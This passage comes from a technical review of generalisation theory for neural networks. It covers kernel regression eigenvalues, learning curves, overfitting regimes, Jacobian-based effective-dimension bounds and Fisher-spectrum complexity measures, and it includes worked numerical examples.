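Simon and colleagues apply this to the parity function, which is +1 or −1 depending on whether a string of d bits has an even or odd number of ones. For a fully connected network's kernel and odd d, Yang and Salman's results on the order of the eigenvalues imply that parity is the least learnable of 2^(d−1) modes, so its learnability is at most N/2^(d−1). With 21 bits, getting the test error below 0.25 takes more than 500,000 examples, out of about two million possible inputs.

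The conservation law also leads to the formula for κ. For any one training set without a ridge, basic linear algebra gives Tᵢᵢ = λᵢ/(λᵢ + κᵢ), where κᵢ depends on the training inputs and all the other modes. Simon and colleagues argue that κᵢ is nearly the same for every mode and training set. If so, the common κ must solve the first equation for the learnabilities to add up to N. Differentiating with respect to the eigenvalues gives the spread of the learned coefficients across training sets, which produces the overfitting factor. Simon and colleagues treat the ridge as a small increase in a very large number of eigenvalues.

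The argument for a common κ is not rigorous because it replaces the eigenfunctions' values at the training inputs with independent Gaussian random numbers. The actual values are dependent, since all the eigenfunctions are evaluated at the same inputs. On a circle, for example, cos 2θ equals 2cos²θ − 1, so the value of cos θ determines the value of cos 2θ.

Several other derivations give the same result. Peter Sollich obtained it in 2001 for Gaussian processes, a closely related statistical method. *Spectrum Dependent Learning Curves in Kernel Regression and Wide Neural Networks* (Bordelon, Canatar and Pehlevan, 2020) adapted his approach to the NTK. *Spectral Bias and Task-Model Alignment Explain Generalization in Kernel Regression* (Canatar, Bordelon and Pehlevan, 2020) gave a fuller treatment using the replica method, a technique from statistical physics that averages over all possible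 training sets by analysing several copies of the problem at once. *Kernel Alignment Risk Estimator* (Jacot, Şimşek and colleagues, 2020) used random matrix theory and called the threshold κ the "signal capture threshold". These derivations all rely on some version of the Gaussian assumption, so their agreement is not independent evidence that the assumption holds for real data.

### Alignment in image data

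In MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, Canatar and colleagues found a real-data counterpart to the worked example. They used the NTK of a two-layer network to distinguish 0s from 1s and, separately, 8s from 9s. The eigenvalues were very similar for the two tasks, but the error fell much faster with N for 0s versus 1s. The formula closely matched both learning curves.

The difference came from the targets. Canatar and colleagues measure alignment by cumulative power, the share of the target's total power in the first k modes. For 0s and 1s, this share rose faster with k. They showed from the formula that, for a fixed kernel and input distribution, a target with more cumulative power at every k has a lower test error relative to its total power at every N. With a Gaussian kernel, which decays smoothly with the distance between inputs, MNIST and CIFAR-10 had similar eigenvalues but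 very different cumulative power.

These predictions require the eigenvalues, the eigenfunctions and the target's coefficients, which Canatar and colleagues computed from the data set, including its labels. Simon and colleagues, following other authors, call the formula the "omniscient risk estimator" because it assumes full knowledge of the inputs and the target. It can explain why one task is easier than another, but someone with only a small labelled sample cannot evaluate it directly.

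There is a way around this, because the formula also implies that

training error = (δ/Nκ)² × test error.

In the worked example with a ridge of 4.5, the training error is 9% of the test error, whatever the target. The training matrix gives an estimate of κ, which makes it possible to estimate the test error without knowing any eigenfunctions. The estimate is

N × yᵀ(K + δI)⁻²y / [trace of (K + δI)⁻¹]²,

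where y is the vector of training labels. Statisticians have used this expression since the 1970s under the name generalised cross-validation. Jacot, Şimşek and colleagues derived it from their theory of the threshold, and found that it predicted test error very accurately on MNIST and on Higgs, a particle-physics data set, for a variety of kernels.

For the NTK from the first section, with rows (1, 1) and (1, 2), the estimate without a ridge is 0.22 for the labels (1, 1), which lie mostly along the eigenvector with the large eigenvalue, and 2.9 for the labels (1, −1), which lie mostly along the eigenvector with the small one. Two examples are far too few for an accurate estimate, but the calculation shows how the estimate depends on the labels.

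### Learning curves

Suppose there is no ridge, the eigenvalues are λᵢ = i^(−a) with a > 1, and the target's power in mode i is vᵢ² = i^(−b) with b > 1. Replacing the sum in the equation for κ with an integral shows that κ is proportional to N^(−a), and so to the N-th eigenvalue. The regression therefore learns roughly the first N modes. Approximating the sum of squared learnabilities in the same way gives (1 − 1/a)N, so the overfitting factor is approximately a, regardless of N.

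Modes beyond the N-th remain mostly unlearned, and their total power is proportional to N^(−(b−1)). Earlier modes also leave small errors, but these matter only if the target has very little power in the tail. In that case, their sum is proportional to N^(−2a). Without noise, the test error therefore falls as N^(−(b−1)) if b is less than 2a + 1, and as N^(−2a) if b is greater.

When a = 1.5 and b = 2, ten times as much data reduces the error by a factor of ten. When a = 1.5 and b = 1.2, it reduces the error by only 37%. The spectrum is the same in both cases, so the exponent of a learning curve usually depends on the target, and the eigenvalues set the limit only for very smooth targets. Spigler and colleagues had already shown in 2019 that the decay rates of the target and the kernel together determine the exponent. These results describe how error changes with the number of examples, and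 the exponents for model size and computing power need further assumptions.

Some learning curves fall in steps. For inputs spread uniformly over a high-dimensional sphere, the NTK's eigenvalues form large groups of equal values, one for each polynomial degree, like those Yang and Salman calculated. In 100 dimensions, learning the linear part of a target takes on the order of 100 examples, and learning the quadratic part takes about 5,000. Canatar and colleagues show that while the regression is learning one degree, the eigenvalues of higher degrees act as an extra ridge and the target's power in those degrees acts as extra noise. In deeper ReLU networks the NTK's eigenvalues fall more slowly, so this extra ridge is larger in the early stages.

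More data can also increase the error. Suppose there are M equal eigenvalues and no ridge. With N < M training examples, each mode has learnability N/M, and the overfitting factor is 1/(1 − N/M). For 100 modes, the factor is 2 at 50 examples, 10 at 90 and 100 at 99. If the labels are noisy, test error therefore peaks near N = M, a form of double descent. Canatar and colleagues found that a large enough ridge removes the peak, and that in this model the best ridge equals the noise variance.

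### Benign, tempered and catastrophic overfitting

*Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic* (Mallinar, Simon and colleagues, 2022) examines how much fitting noisy labels perfectly harms test error as N grows. This overfitting is benign if the test error approaches the noise variance σ², the best possible value; tempered if it approaches a constant above σ²; and catastrophic if it grows without limit. Mallinar and colleagues derived conditions for each outcome in kernel regression.

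The overfitting factor E₀ determines which of the three outcomes occurs. Once N is large enough to learn the target, the remaining error is E₀ × σ². Without a ridge, the denominator of E₀, N − Σ Lᵢ², equals the sum of Lᵢ(1 − Lᵢ), which is large only if many modes are partly learned. Noise therefore adds little error when the regression spreads it thinly over many modes.

| Eigenvalues | Overfitting factor for large N | Kind of overfitting |
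|---|---|---|
| 1/(i log² i) | Approaches 1, slowly | Benign |
| i^(−a), with a > 1 | Approaches a | Tempered |
| Each half the previous one | About 0.69N | Catastrophic |

In the last case, the learnabilities drop from nearly 1 to nearly 0 within a few modes around the N-th, so the model fits all the noise with those few modes.

Overfitting is also almost harmless when the kernel has a few large eigenvalues and a very long, flat tail. With N = 1,000, four eigenvalues of 9 and a million of 0.000001, the regression learns the top four modes almost completely, while each of the others has a learnability of about 0.001. The overfitting factor is 1.005, and a target made of the top four modes has a test error barely above the noise, even though the regression fits every noisy label exactly.

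With d-dimensional inputs, the ReLU NTK has power-law exponent a = 1 + 1/d, so its overfitting factor is also 1 + 1/d, which is 2 for one-dimensional inputs and 1.1 for ten-dimensional ones. A ReLU network in the lazy regime would therefore show tempered overfitting, which is milder in higher dimensions. For images, the power law may begin only at ranks too high to observe with any data set, which would make the prediction hard to test.

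Mallinar and colleagues also report experiments on synthetic and natural data in which deep networks of the kind used in practice show tempered overfitting. These experiments suggest that the common description of overfitting in deep networks as benign is too optimistic when the labels are noisy.

A suitable ridge can prevent noise from causing excess test error that persists as N grows. In the power-law case, if the ridge is chosen so that κ falls to zero more slowly than N^(−a), the number of learned modes divided by N also falls to zero. The overfitting factor then approaches 1, and the regression still eventually learns every mode.

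### What has been proved

Cheng and Montanari (2022), in *Dimension free ridge regression*, proved the formula for a large class of models, including those with infinitely many modes. They bound the formula's relative error, so the bounds remain useful when the test error is tiny. The relative error is at most about 1/N for the noise term and 1/√N for the noise-free term, up to logarithms and factors that depend on the spectrum and the ridge.

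Cheng and Montanari's theorem requires the eigenfunction features, rescaled to unit variance, to be independent with light tails or to satisfy a "convex concentration" property, under which every slowly varying convex function of the features stays close to its average. It also limits how much of the eigenvalue total can lie in the tail. For the noise-free term, the target must make the sum of vᵢ²/λᵢ² finite. In the power-law example, this requires b > 2a + 1, which excludes all targets whose own decay sets the exponent of the learning curve. They suspect that the finite-sum condition is an artefact of the proof.

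*A non-asymptotic theory of Kernel Ridge Regression* (Misiakiewicz and Saeed, 2024) removed that condition. Its theorem allows any target with a finite mean square, provided the target's higher moments do not grow too quickly. It also weakens the earlier condition on the features, which had ruled out most non-linear kernels on a sphere. The new condition splits the modes into two groups. The leading modes must have reasonably light tails, and quadratic expressions in them must stay close to their averages. The remaining modes need not meet these requirements individually, but their combined contribution to the kernel matrix must be close to a multiple of the identity matrix, so that this contribution acts as a ridge.

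Misiakiewicz and Saeed verified these conditions for kernels that depend only on the inner product of two inputs, when the inputs are spread uniformly over a sphere. The relative error of the formula is then at most of order d^(−1/4), ignoring logarithmic factors. The value of d^(−1/4) is about 0.13 for the dimension of CIFAR-10 images and 0.45 for d = 24. In their simulations with d = 24, the formula was far more accurate than that, even for small N and for curves with several peaks.

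They also proved that generalised cross-validation, which estimates test error from the training data, is accurate under the same general conditions as the formula. This holds for all ridges in a range that includes zero.

Nobody has verified such conditions for photographs or handwritten digits, so the support for the formula on such data is experimental. Misiakiewicz and Saeed found good agreement between the formula and regression on MNIST for training sets of 2 to 20,000 images, using the NTK of a depth-5 ReLU network and two Gaussian kernels. They estimated the eigenvalues and the target's coefficients from 25,000 images.

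The formula can fail, for example when one eigenfunction equals 100 on one input in 10,000 and zero on all the others, which gives it a mean square of 1. If its eigenvalue is far above κ, the formula gives it a learnability of nearly 1. But in 99% of training sets with 100 examples, the eigenfunction is zero on every input, so the regression learns nothing about it. An independent Gaussian variable would almost never be so close to zero on every training example. Misiakiewicz and Saeed note that it is easy to construct kernels whose test error varies between training sets however large N is. For such kernels, no formula for the average error can describe a typical training set.

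### Predicting the eigenvalues from the data

Applying the formula to real data usually requires building a large kernel matrix and computing its eigenvectors. Karkada, Turnbull and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Kernel Regression Learning Curves from Only Raw Data Statistics*, replace that step with an approximate expression for the eigenvalues and eigenfunctions. The expression applies to kernels that do not change when both inputs rotate together, including the NTKs of fully connected networks.

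The construction begins with the covariance matrix of the inputs. Its eigenvectors are the directions of greatest variation in the data, and its eigenvalues γ₁, γ₂, … are the variances along them. Let z₁, z₂, … be an input's coordinates along these directions, rescaled to unit variance. The proposed eigenfunctions are products of Hermite polynomials in these coordinates. Hermite polynomials, such as z and (z² − 1)/√2, are orthogonal for Gaussian data.

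For inputs of typical length, Karkada and colleagues write the kernel as a power series in the inner product x·x′, with coefficients cₖ/k!. Under their Hermite eigenstructure ansatz (an educated guess at the form of the solution), the eigenvalue of a polynomial of total degree k is cₖ multiplied by γᵢ for each factor of zᵢ in the polynomial's leading term. If γ₁ = 0.5 and γ₂ = 0.2, the mode (z₁² − 1)/√2 has eigenvalue 0.25c₂ and the mode z₁z₂ has eigenvalue 0.1c₂, so the kernel learns the first with fewer examples.

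Karkada and colleagues proved their eigenvalue prediction for Gaussian data in two limits, one for a Gaussian kernel whose width goes to infinity and the other for an inner-product kernel whose coefficients cₖ fall faster and faster with k. Neither theorem covers the NTK of a ReLU network. Because ReLU has a kink, the kernel's coefficients eventually grow so fast that the predicted eigenvalues diverge, and they have to cut the series off, usually at a degree between 5 and 10. For this kernel, the prediction is an approximation supported by experiments.

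The tests used CIFAR-5m (more than five million synthetic images resembling CIFAR-10), photographs of house numbers, and a low-resolution version of ImageNet. The predicted eigenvalues and eigenfunctions closely matched the computed ones. To predict a learning curve, Karkada and colleagues also had to express the target in Hermite polynomials, using 80,000 labelled images. Real images are not exactly Gaussian, so the polynomials are not quite orthogonal, and the predictions for real labels were often far off without a correction for this.

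With the correction, they predicted the learning curves of Gaussian and Laplace kernels on real classification tasks, such as telling vehicles from animals. The Laplace kernel, like the ReLU NTK, has a kink where its two inputs coincide. In their main tests, the learning curves for the ReLU NTK use artificial targets. For that kernel, they also had to even out the variances of the images and rescale every image to the same length.

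The approximation fails when the kernel is too narrow. For the Laplace kernel and the ReLU NTK, it also requires data that vary in many directions (effectively about 20 for the Laplace kernel, as a rule of thumb). It works better on more complex data, which is unusual for a theory of learning. It was less accurate for MNIST than for CIFAR-10, and least accurate for a table of mushroom characteristics, whose main coordinates are far from Gaussian.

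Karkada and colleagues also tested the predicted order of learning outside the lazy regime. They trained ReLU networks with two hidden layers of width 8,192 on one Hermite polynomial at a time, using Gaussian data and CIFAR-5m, and measured how long each network took to reach an error of 0.1. Changes in the first layer's weights confirmed that these networks were learning features. Training time was proportional to λ^(−1/2), where λ is the eigenvalue predicted for the NTK at initialisation. In the lazy regime, it was proportional to 1/λ, as kernel theory requires.

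A polynomial with an eigenvalue 100 times smaller thus took about 10 times as long to learn with feature learning, and 100 times as long without it. The initial kernel still predicted which polynomials the network would learn first, but it overestimated how much longer the later ones would take. The networks were trained on fresh data at every step, so the experiment measured training time and did not test the formula for test error at a given N.

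## Proved bounds from the tangent kernel and the trained Jacobian

The formula for kernel regression gives the test error, whereas a bound gives only an upper limit on it. If a classifier mislabels 5% of new images, a bound of 6% on its error rate is informative. A bound of 300% is also true, but researchers call it vacuous because no error rate can exceed 100%. A loose bound can still be useful if it rises and falls with the actual error. Bounds can also cover networks with no known exact formula for the test error, including networks that learn features.

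### Degrees of freedom in each layer

Karakida and colleagues cited three studies as linking eigenvalues to generalisation, including Suzuki's 2018 error bound. Suzuki had already set out the argument in *Fast learning rate of deep learning via a kernel perspective* (2017). Suzuki assumes that the labels are the values of an unknown function plus Gaussian noise, and that this function is itself a deep network, possibly with infinitely many units in each layer. Each layer then defines a kernel, whose value for two inputs is the product of a unit's activities on those inputs, averaged over the layer's units.

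Suzuki measures a layer's complexity by its degrees of freedom, the effective dimension of its kernel with ridge λ. The value of λ sets the allowed error when a finite layer replaces the infinite one. A finite layer stays within that error if its width is proportional to the degrees of freedom, up to a logarithmic factor.

The resulting bound on the squared test error has two main terms, one proportional to the sum of λ over the layers and the other to the number of weights divided by N, times log N. Lowering λ reduces the first term but requires wider layers, which increases the second. If every layer's eigenvalues fall as 1/j², where j is the eigenvalue's rank, choosing λ to minimise the bound makes it fall as N^(−1/2) for a deep network and as N^(−2/3) for a network with one hidden layer, ignoring logarithms. The N^(−2/3) rate is also the best possible for kernel ridge regression with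 such eigenvalues.

These kernels belong to the layers of the unknown function, so they are not tangent kernels and nobody can compute them before training. Because the second part of the bound depends on the number of weights, the bound is also vacuous for networks with more weights than examples, which are the networks that prompted interest in eigenvalues. The bound applies to the network with the lowest training error among all those of a given size with bounded weights. *Towards a Statistical Understanding of Neural Networks* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) points out that such a guarantee does not show that training reaches that network.

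### Labels weighted by the inverse kernel

Arora, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Optimization and Generalization for Overparameterized Two-Layer Neural Networks*, proved a bound for the network that gradient descent actually finds. Their network has one hidden layer of ReLU units and trains only that layer's weights, under squared loss. The inputs have length 1 and the labels lie between −1 and 1. In the limit of infinite width, the NTK matrix K of this network has the entries

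x·x′ (π − arccos(x·x′)) / 2π.

If the hidden layer is wide enough and the initial weights small enough, the expected test loss is, with high probability, at most

√(2yᵀK⁻¹y/N)

plus a term that shrinks roughly as 1/√N. The bound holds for any loss between 0 and 1 that is zero for a perfect prediction and changes no faster than the prediction does. For two-class labels, it also covers the error rate. It does not depend on the width, and anyone with the training data can compute its main term without training a network.

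The score yᵀK⁻¹y equals the sum of cᵢ²/λᵢ, where λᵢ is the i-th eigenvalue of K and cᵢ is the labels' component along the corresponding eigenvector. Labels that lie along eigenvectors with small eigenvalues therefore have high scores. For the small NTK from the first section, with rows (1, 1) and (1, 2), the labels (1, 1) have a score of 1 and the labels (1, −1) have a score of 5.

The score is the squared distance the weights move during training. Moving the predictions by cᵢ along an eigenvector takes a parameter change of length at least cᵢ/√λᵢ, so the shortest change that fits all the labels has squared length yᵀK⁻¹y. Arora and colleagues proved that in a very wide network, gradient descent moves the weights by at most about the length of this change. Networks that stay so close to their initial weights cannot fit many different sets of labels. Their Rademacher complexity, which measures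 how well the functions in a class can match random signs, is at most about √(yᵀK⁻¹y/2N), and doubling this gives the bound, by a standard theorem.

Random labels score badly because, on average, they are spread evenly across the eigenvectors, including those with small eigenvalues. If each label is +1 or −1 at random, cᵢ² averages 1 for every eigenvector, so the average score is the sum of 1/λᵢ. The diagonal entries of K are all 1/2, so the eigenvalues average 1/2 and their reciprocals add up to at least 2N. Substituting 2N for the score gives a bound of 2 for any number of examples. This is vacuous for a loss that cannot exceed 1, as it should be, because no method can predict random labels.

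By contrast, suppose each label is β·x for a fixed vector β of length 1. Arora and colleagues proved that √(yᵀK⁻¹y) is then at most 3, so the main term is at most 0.13 for 1,000 examples and 0.04 for 10,000. They proved similar limits for even powers of β·x and for sums of such functions.

Arora and colleagues tested the score on pairs of classes from MNIST and CIFAR-10. The eigenvalues of K fell quickly, and the true labels lay mostly along the top eigenvectors, while random labels were spread almost evenly over all of them. Gradient descent fitted the true labels faster than random ones, and was slowest on labels chosen to lie along the eigenvector with the smallest eigenvalue. When they replaced a growing share of the true labels with random ones, the bound's main term rose almost in step with the test error.

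This experiment varied the labels but kept the inputs and kernel fixed, so it supports the part of the score that measures target alignment. It does not test whether the score can rank architectures or distinguish good trained weights from bad ones.

The bound can also fall much more slowly than the error. In the noise-free power-law example from the previous section, with eigenvalues i^(−1.5) and target power i^(−2), the root-mean-square error falls as N^(−1/2). A rough calculation shows that yᵀK⁻¹y grows as √N, so the bound falls only as N^(−1/4). Ten times as much data reduces the error by 68% and the bound by 44%.

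Label noise is worse, because it behaves like random labels. Noise of variance σ² adds at least 2σ²N to the average score, so the bound cannot fall much below 2σ, however much data there is. The bound therefore cannot identify cases in which a network fits noisy labels perfectly with little harm to its test error.

### What the smallest eigenvalue proves

Many theorems about the NTK concern its smallest eigenvalue, λ₀. Murray and colleagues call lower bounds on λ₀ a standard technique for proving that training converges. Du and colleagues proved in 2018 that if λ₀ is positive, the network is wide enough and the learning rate η is small enough, each step of gradient descent multiplies the training loss by at most 1 − ηλ₀/2, so the loss goes to zero. For the kernel K above, λ₀ is positive whenever no two training inputs are parallel, which holds for most real data sets. Arora and colleagues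 built on this theorem, and later work extended such guarantees to deep networks.

The required widths are enormous. Du and colleagues' theorem requires a width of order N⁶/λ₀⁴ or more, and for 1,000 examples, N⁶ alone is 10¹⁸.

These theorems prove that the network can fit its training data and that gradient descent finds a fit. But they hold for any labels, including random ones, so they don't prove that the fit generalises, as Bowman and Montúfar stress in *Spectral Bias Outside the Training Set for Deep Networks*. Putting λ₀ into the bound on test loss does not help. For labels of ±1, λ₀ only implies that yᵀK⁻¹y is at most N/λ₀, which gives a ceiling of √(2/λ₀). Since λ₀ cannot exceed the average eigenvalue of 1/2, that ceiling is never below 2. In practice, too, well-conditioned kernels did not help Xiao and colleagues' very deep chaotic networks generalise.

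Results about the largest eigenvalues describe more of the error outside the training set. Bowman and Montúfar compared a finite network with an idealised network of infinite width trained on infinite data. In the idealised network, the error along each eigenfunction of the kernel decays over the whole input distribution at a rate equal to that eigenfunction's eigenvalue. They proved that a finite network behaves similarly early in training, most closely along the eigenfunctions with the largest eigenvalues. The theorem covers deep fully connected, convolutional and residual networks. It assumes noiseless labels and smooth activation functions, which rules out ReLU, and requires the width to grow only in proportion to the number of training examples.

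The restriction to early training is important. Up to time T, the squared distance between the two networks' predictions is at most T²ε if the width is of order T⁴/ε² and the number of examples is of order T²/ε², ignoring logarithms. Training for twice as long with the same guarantee requires dividing ε by four, which takes 256 times the width and 64 times the data. The part of the target in the tail of the spectrum takes a long time to learn because its eigenvalues are small, so the theorem gives little information about it.

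### An effective dimension for the trained network

The tangent-kernel results so far all rely on the kernel at initialisation. A June 2026 theorem by Kharel and colleagues uses the Jacobian after training instead. It holds for networks of any width and allows the gradients to change during training in ways that depend on the labels, so it does not need Step 3 of the claim, that a trained network predicts as some fixed kernel would.

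In the theorem, the N training inputs are fixed and only the label noise is random. Training minimises half the mean squared error plus a ridge penalty, (λ/2)‖θ‖², and ends at a local minimum, which need not be the lowest. The minimum must be non-degenerate, meaning the penalised loss has positive curvature in every direction. The generalisation gap is the expected loss on fresh noisy labels at the same inputs, minus the training loss.

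Let G = JᵀJ/N, with the Jacobian J taken at the trained parameters, and let H be the Hessian of the penalised loss. H is the sum of G, the residual curvature and λ times the identity matrix. The effective dimension is then

d = trace of (H⁻¹G)².

If the model is linear in its parameters, the residual curvature is zero and d is the squared version of the ridge effective dimension. That squared version was 1.08 in the first section's example, which had eigenvalues of 10, 1 and 0.1 and a ridge of 1.

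Residual curvature can change d a lot. If it is −0.5 along the second eigenvector and zero elsewhere, the Hessian in that direction is 1 − 0.5 + 1 = 1.5 instead of 2. That direction then contributes (1/1.5)² = 0.44 instead of 0.25, and d rises to 1.28. If the residual curvature is −1.5, the direction contributes 4 and d is 4.8, which is more than the model's three directions. So d can be large even when the Jacobian has few large eigenvalues.

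### From one changed label to the gap

The proof begins with how the trained network responds to its labels. Suppose that label k rises by a small amount ε. At the old minimum, the gradient of the penalised loss changes from zero to −εgₖ/N, where gₖ is the gradient of the network's output on example k. To return to a minimum, the parameters have to move by εH⁻¹gₖ/N. The prediction on example j therefore changes at the rate

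gⱼᵀH⁻¹gₖ/N

per unit change in label k.

The next step in the proof is to replace one label with an independent draw from the same distribution and train again. The two training sets have the same distribution, so the prediction on any given input has the same mean in both cases. The expected squared difference between the two predictions is therefore at most four times the variance of the prediction.

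Kharel and colleagues bound that variance with the Brascamp–Lieb inequality. For Gaussian noise of variance σ², the inequality limits the variance of a prediction to σ² times the expected sum of its squared derivatives with respect to the labels. For training example j, this sum is gⱼᵀH⁻¹GH⁻¹gⱼ/N, and its average over the training examples equals d/N. Replacing a label therefore changes the predictions by an average squared amount of at most 4σ²D/N, where D is the expected value of d.

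The last step goes from stable predictions to the gap. The expected gap equals the average extra loss on a label when the network has trained on a substitute for it. Under squared loss, this extra loss is the residual times the change in the prediction, plus half the squared change. Applying the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality to the product gives

expected gap ≤ √(8σ²RD/N) + 2σ²D/N,

where R is the expected training loss.

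Suppose the noise variance is 1, the training loss is 0.5, the effective dimension is 20 and N = 2,000. The first term is √0.04 = 0.2 and the second is 0.02, so the gap is at most 0.22. The number of parameters does not appear in the bound, so any network with these values has the same bound.

For ordinary linear regression with 20 parameters, no ridge and the same noise, the bound is 22 times too large. The effective dimension is 20, the training loss is about 0.5, and the expected gap is σ² × 20/N = 0.01. Most of the excess comes from the bound's first term, which shrinks only as 1/√N while the true gap shrinks as 1/N.

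### When the effective dimension is small

The theorem is useful only if d is much smaller than N, and Kharel and colleagues give a geometric reason why it might be. Suppose that every training example's gradient lies within a distance ε of one of K points in parameter space. The gradients then lie close to a space of at most K dimensions. The K largest eigenvalues of G add at most 1 each to the effective dimension, and the others add at most ε²/λ in total. Without residual curvature, d is therefore at most K + ε²/λ.

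In a ReLU network with one hidden layer, the gradient changes linearly with the input as long as the same hidden units stay active. The pieces to count are then the activation regions (sets of inputs that activate the same units) that contain data. If the inputs also lie on a low-dimensional surface, that surface's dimension replaces the number of coordinates per input in the bound.

The main experiments used ReLU networks with one hidden layer of 512 units and 51,712 parameters. Each input had 100 values, and the inputs lay on a four-dimensional surface. With 4,096 examples, the median effective dimension fell from 12.6 at initialisation to 3.52 after training. This calculation used a ridge of about 0.01 and left out residual curvature. Training had compressed the Jacobian, an effect that a theory based on the initial kernel cannot describe.

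However, the ridge used in training was only about 0.00004, and a smaller ridge means a larger effective dimension. At a ridge of 0.0003, the trained network's effective dimension was already 36.7. The best geometric upper bound at that ridge was 598, which is well below the number of examples but 16 times the actual value.

In a separate experiment with 2,048 examples, the number of occupied activation regions was orders of magnitude below the parameter count of 51,712. Part of this gap is due to the sample size, because 2,048 examples can occupy at most 2,048 regions.

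Kharel and colleagues also computed a score with the same form as the bound and compared it with the gap on held-out data. The table gives medians over five runs, so the ratios differ slightly from those of the other columns.

| Data | N | Observed gap | Score | Score/gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, 4-dimensional | 512 | 0.553 | 1.182 | 2.21 |
| Synthetic, 4-dimensional | 1,024 | 0.340 | 0.904 | 2.67 |
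| Synthetic, 8-dimensional | 1,024 | 0.612 | 1.008 | 1.65 |
| Synthetic, 8-dimensional | 2,048 | 0.472 | 0.768 | 1.63 |
| California house prices | 2,048 | 0.047 | 0.137 | 2.92 |
| Wine quality | 2,048 | 0.156 | 0.291 | 1.87 |

The score is always above the gap and usually within a factor of three. In another set of runs, on the critical temperatures of superconductors, it was about six times the gap (0.204 against 0.032). The score separates the two real data sets from the synthetic ones, but it ranks two of the six pairs of synthetic cases in the wrong order. For example, the case with four dimensions and 512 examples has a higher score but a smaller gap than the case with eight dimensions and 1,024 examples.

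The score, however, differs from the theorem's bound in three ways. It uses a ridge chosen for the analysis instead of the training ridge, it sets the noise variance to 1 whatever the actual noise, and it is compared with the gap on new inputs, whereas the theorem covers only new labels at the training inputs. If the noise in the first row had a standard deviation of 0.1, which is typical of the synthetic data in a companion experiment, the same formula would give about 0.06, far below the observed gap of 0.553. That would not contradict the theorem, but it would mean that most of the gap came from the new inputs and that the score exceeded the gap only because the variance was set to 1.

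### The theorem's premises

With the inputs held fixed, generalisation means predicting fresh labels at the same inputs. A network that fits every noisy label exactly has a mean squared error of 2σ² on fresh labels, because the variances of the old and new label noise add. The theorem's setting therefore rules out the benign overfitting that occurs with some kernels on new inputs. Kharel and colleagues sketch an extension to random Gaussian inputs but leave it to future work.

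Squared loss is less of a restriction, because a version of the argument works for other smooth losses, with each example's gradient weighted by how sensitive the loss is to its label. The simplest version requires the loss's curvature to stay above some positive number. The usual loss for classifiers doesn't meet this condition, because its curvature approaches zero as predictions become confident.

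The noise must be independent across examples and strongly log-concave, which means roughly that its density falls off at least as fast as a Gaussian's. The proof uses this only to bound the variance, so the theorem also holds for any noise that satisfies a similar inequality, with a different constant in place of σ². Heavy-tailed noise needs separate treatment. The theorem does not cover class labels, because they take only a few values and have no density.

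A stronger premise is that training finds minima whose predictions vary smoothly enough with the labels for the proof's formula for their rates of change to hold. Kharel and colleagues give an example where this fails, a model with one parameter and one data point whose output is θ + 2 sin θ. For a range of labels, the loss has minima at θ = 2π/3 and θ = 10π/3, where the output's derivative is zero, so the effective dimension is also zero. If the training rule picks the first minimum for labels below 2π and the second for labels above it, the prediction jumps from 3.8 to 8.7. The theorem's formula would limit the expected squared change to zero, but it is about 12 for labels spread symmetrically around 2π.

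They checked this premise on a small ReLU network with 220 parameters and 64 examples, following the trained solution as one label gradually changed. Of the 24 paths, 13 matched the predicted rates of change. Only seven of those were consistent with a true minimum, while the other six followed stationary points where the loss curved downwards in some direction. On the remaining 11 paths, the median error in the predicted change was 36%, and some hidden unit was typically almost exactly at its kink, where the second derivatives do not exist. Retraining from scratch still gave almost the same predictions on all 24 paths, with a relative difference of at most 0.5%. The predictions were stable even where the theorem's conditions failed, so the theorem may not explain their stability.

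Inferring d from the Jacobian's eigenvalues also requires measuring a curvature factor, which is the smallest ratio of the penalised loss's curvature to that of G plus the ridge, over the directions that affect the predictions. Dividing the squared ridge effective dimension by the square of this factor gives an upper limit on d. In the example with a residual curvature of −0.5, the factor is 1.5/2 = 0.75 and the limit is 1.93, compared with an actual d of 1.28. With a factor of 0.1, the limit would be 100 times the squared ridge effective dimension.

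A simpler check requires the largest absolute residual curvature to be smaller than the ridge. But Kharel and colleagues proved that this never holds at a non-zero solution for a ReLU network with one hidden layer and no biases, when both layers are trained. Multiplying all the weights by a common factor multiplies the output by the square of that factor, so the residual curvature in that direction is exactly −λ, equal in size to the ridge. Their experiments used such networks, so they applied the simpler check only at ridges larger than the one used in training. At those ridges, the value computed from the Jacobian's eigenvalues closely tracked a direct estimate of the effective dimension.

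## Complexity measures built from the Fisher spectrum

The effective dimension in Kharel and colleagues' bound counts only the directions in parameter space that noticeably change a trained network's predictions. Several older complexity measures apply the same idea to the Fisher matrix. Moving the parameters along an eigenvector with a tiny eigenvalue changes the predictions little, so that direction should add little to the network's complexity. Some of these measures come with a theorem about test error, while others rely on the general principle that simpler models predict better.

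### The cost of one parameter

Suppose a model has one parameter θ, so its Fisher matrix is a single number λ, and the best-fitting value of θ is close to zero. Moving θ a distance t from that value raises the total loss on N examples by about ½Nλt². Values of θ within about 1/√(Nλ) of the best one therefore fit the data almost equally well, and stating θ more precisely than that barely improves the fit.

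To turn this into a cost, give θ a Gaussian prior (a distribution chosen before seeing the data) with mean zero and variance s. The average of exp(−½Nλθ²) over the prior is (1 + Nsλ)^(−1/2), and minus the logarithm of this average is

cost = ½ log(1 + Nsλ).

With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, which is about 1.44 bits. For N = 1,000 and s = 1, the costs are:

| Eigenvalue λ | Cost in nats |
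|---|---|
| 1 | 3.45 |
| 0.001 | 0.35 |
| 0.000001 | 0.0005 |
| 0 | 0 |

The Bayesian information criterion (BIC), a standard formula for choosing between models, adds a penalty of ½ log N for every parameter, or 3.45 nats here, regardless of its eigenvalue. A million parameters would add 3.45 million nats to the penalty, so BIC almost always selects a small network.

This complexity measure is closely related to the effective dimension from kernel ridge regression. When log N rises by a small amount, the contribution from a direction with eigenvalue λ rises by half that amount times λ/(λ + 1/(Ns)). The sum of these fractions over all directions is the effective dimension with a ridge of 1/(Ns).

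### Description length

Under the minimum description length principle, the best model is the one that gives the shortest encoding of the data, including the description of the model itself. For a model with P parameters, the classical approximation to this length is the sum of the misfit to the data, (P/2) log(N/2π), and the logarithm of the integral of √det F over all parameter values. The last two terms are unsuitable for deep networks. The second term grows with P, and the third depends on det F, which is zero whenever F has a zero eigenvalue, as it must when P exceeds the number of training outputs.

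Sun and Nielsen (2019), in *A Geometric Modeling of Occam's Razor in Deep Learning*, replaced these terms with one that stays finite. With a Gaussian prior of variance s on every weight, their description length is

misfit + ½ Σ log(1 + Nsλᵢ) + a remainder that does not grow with N or P,

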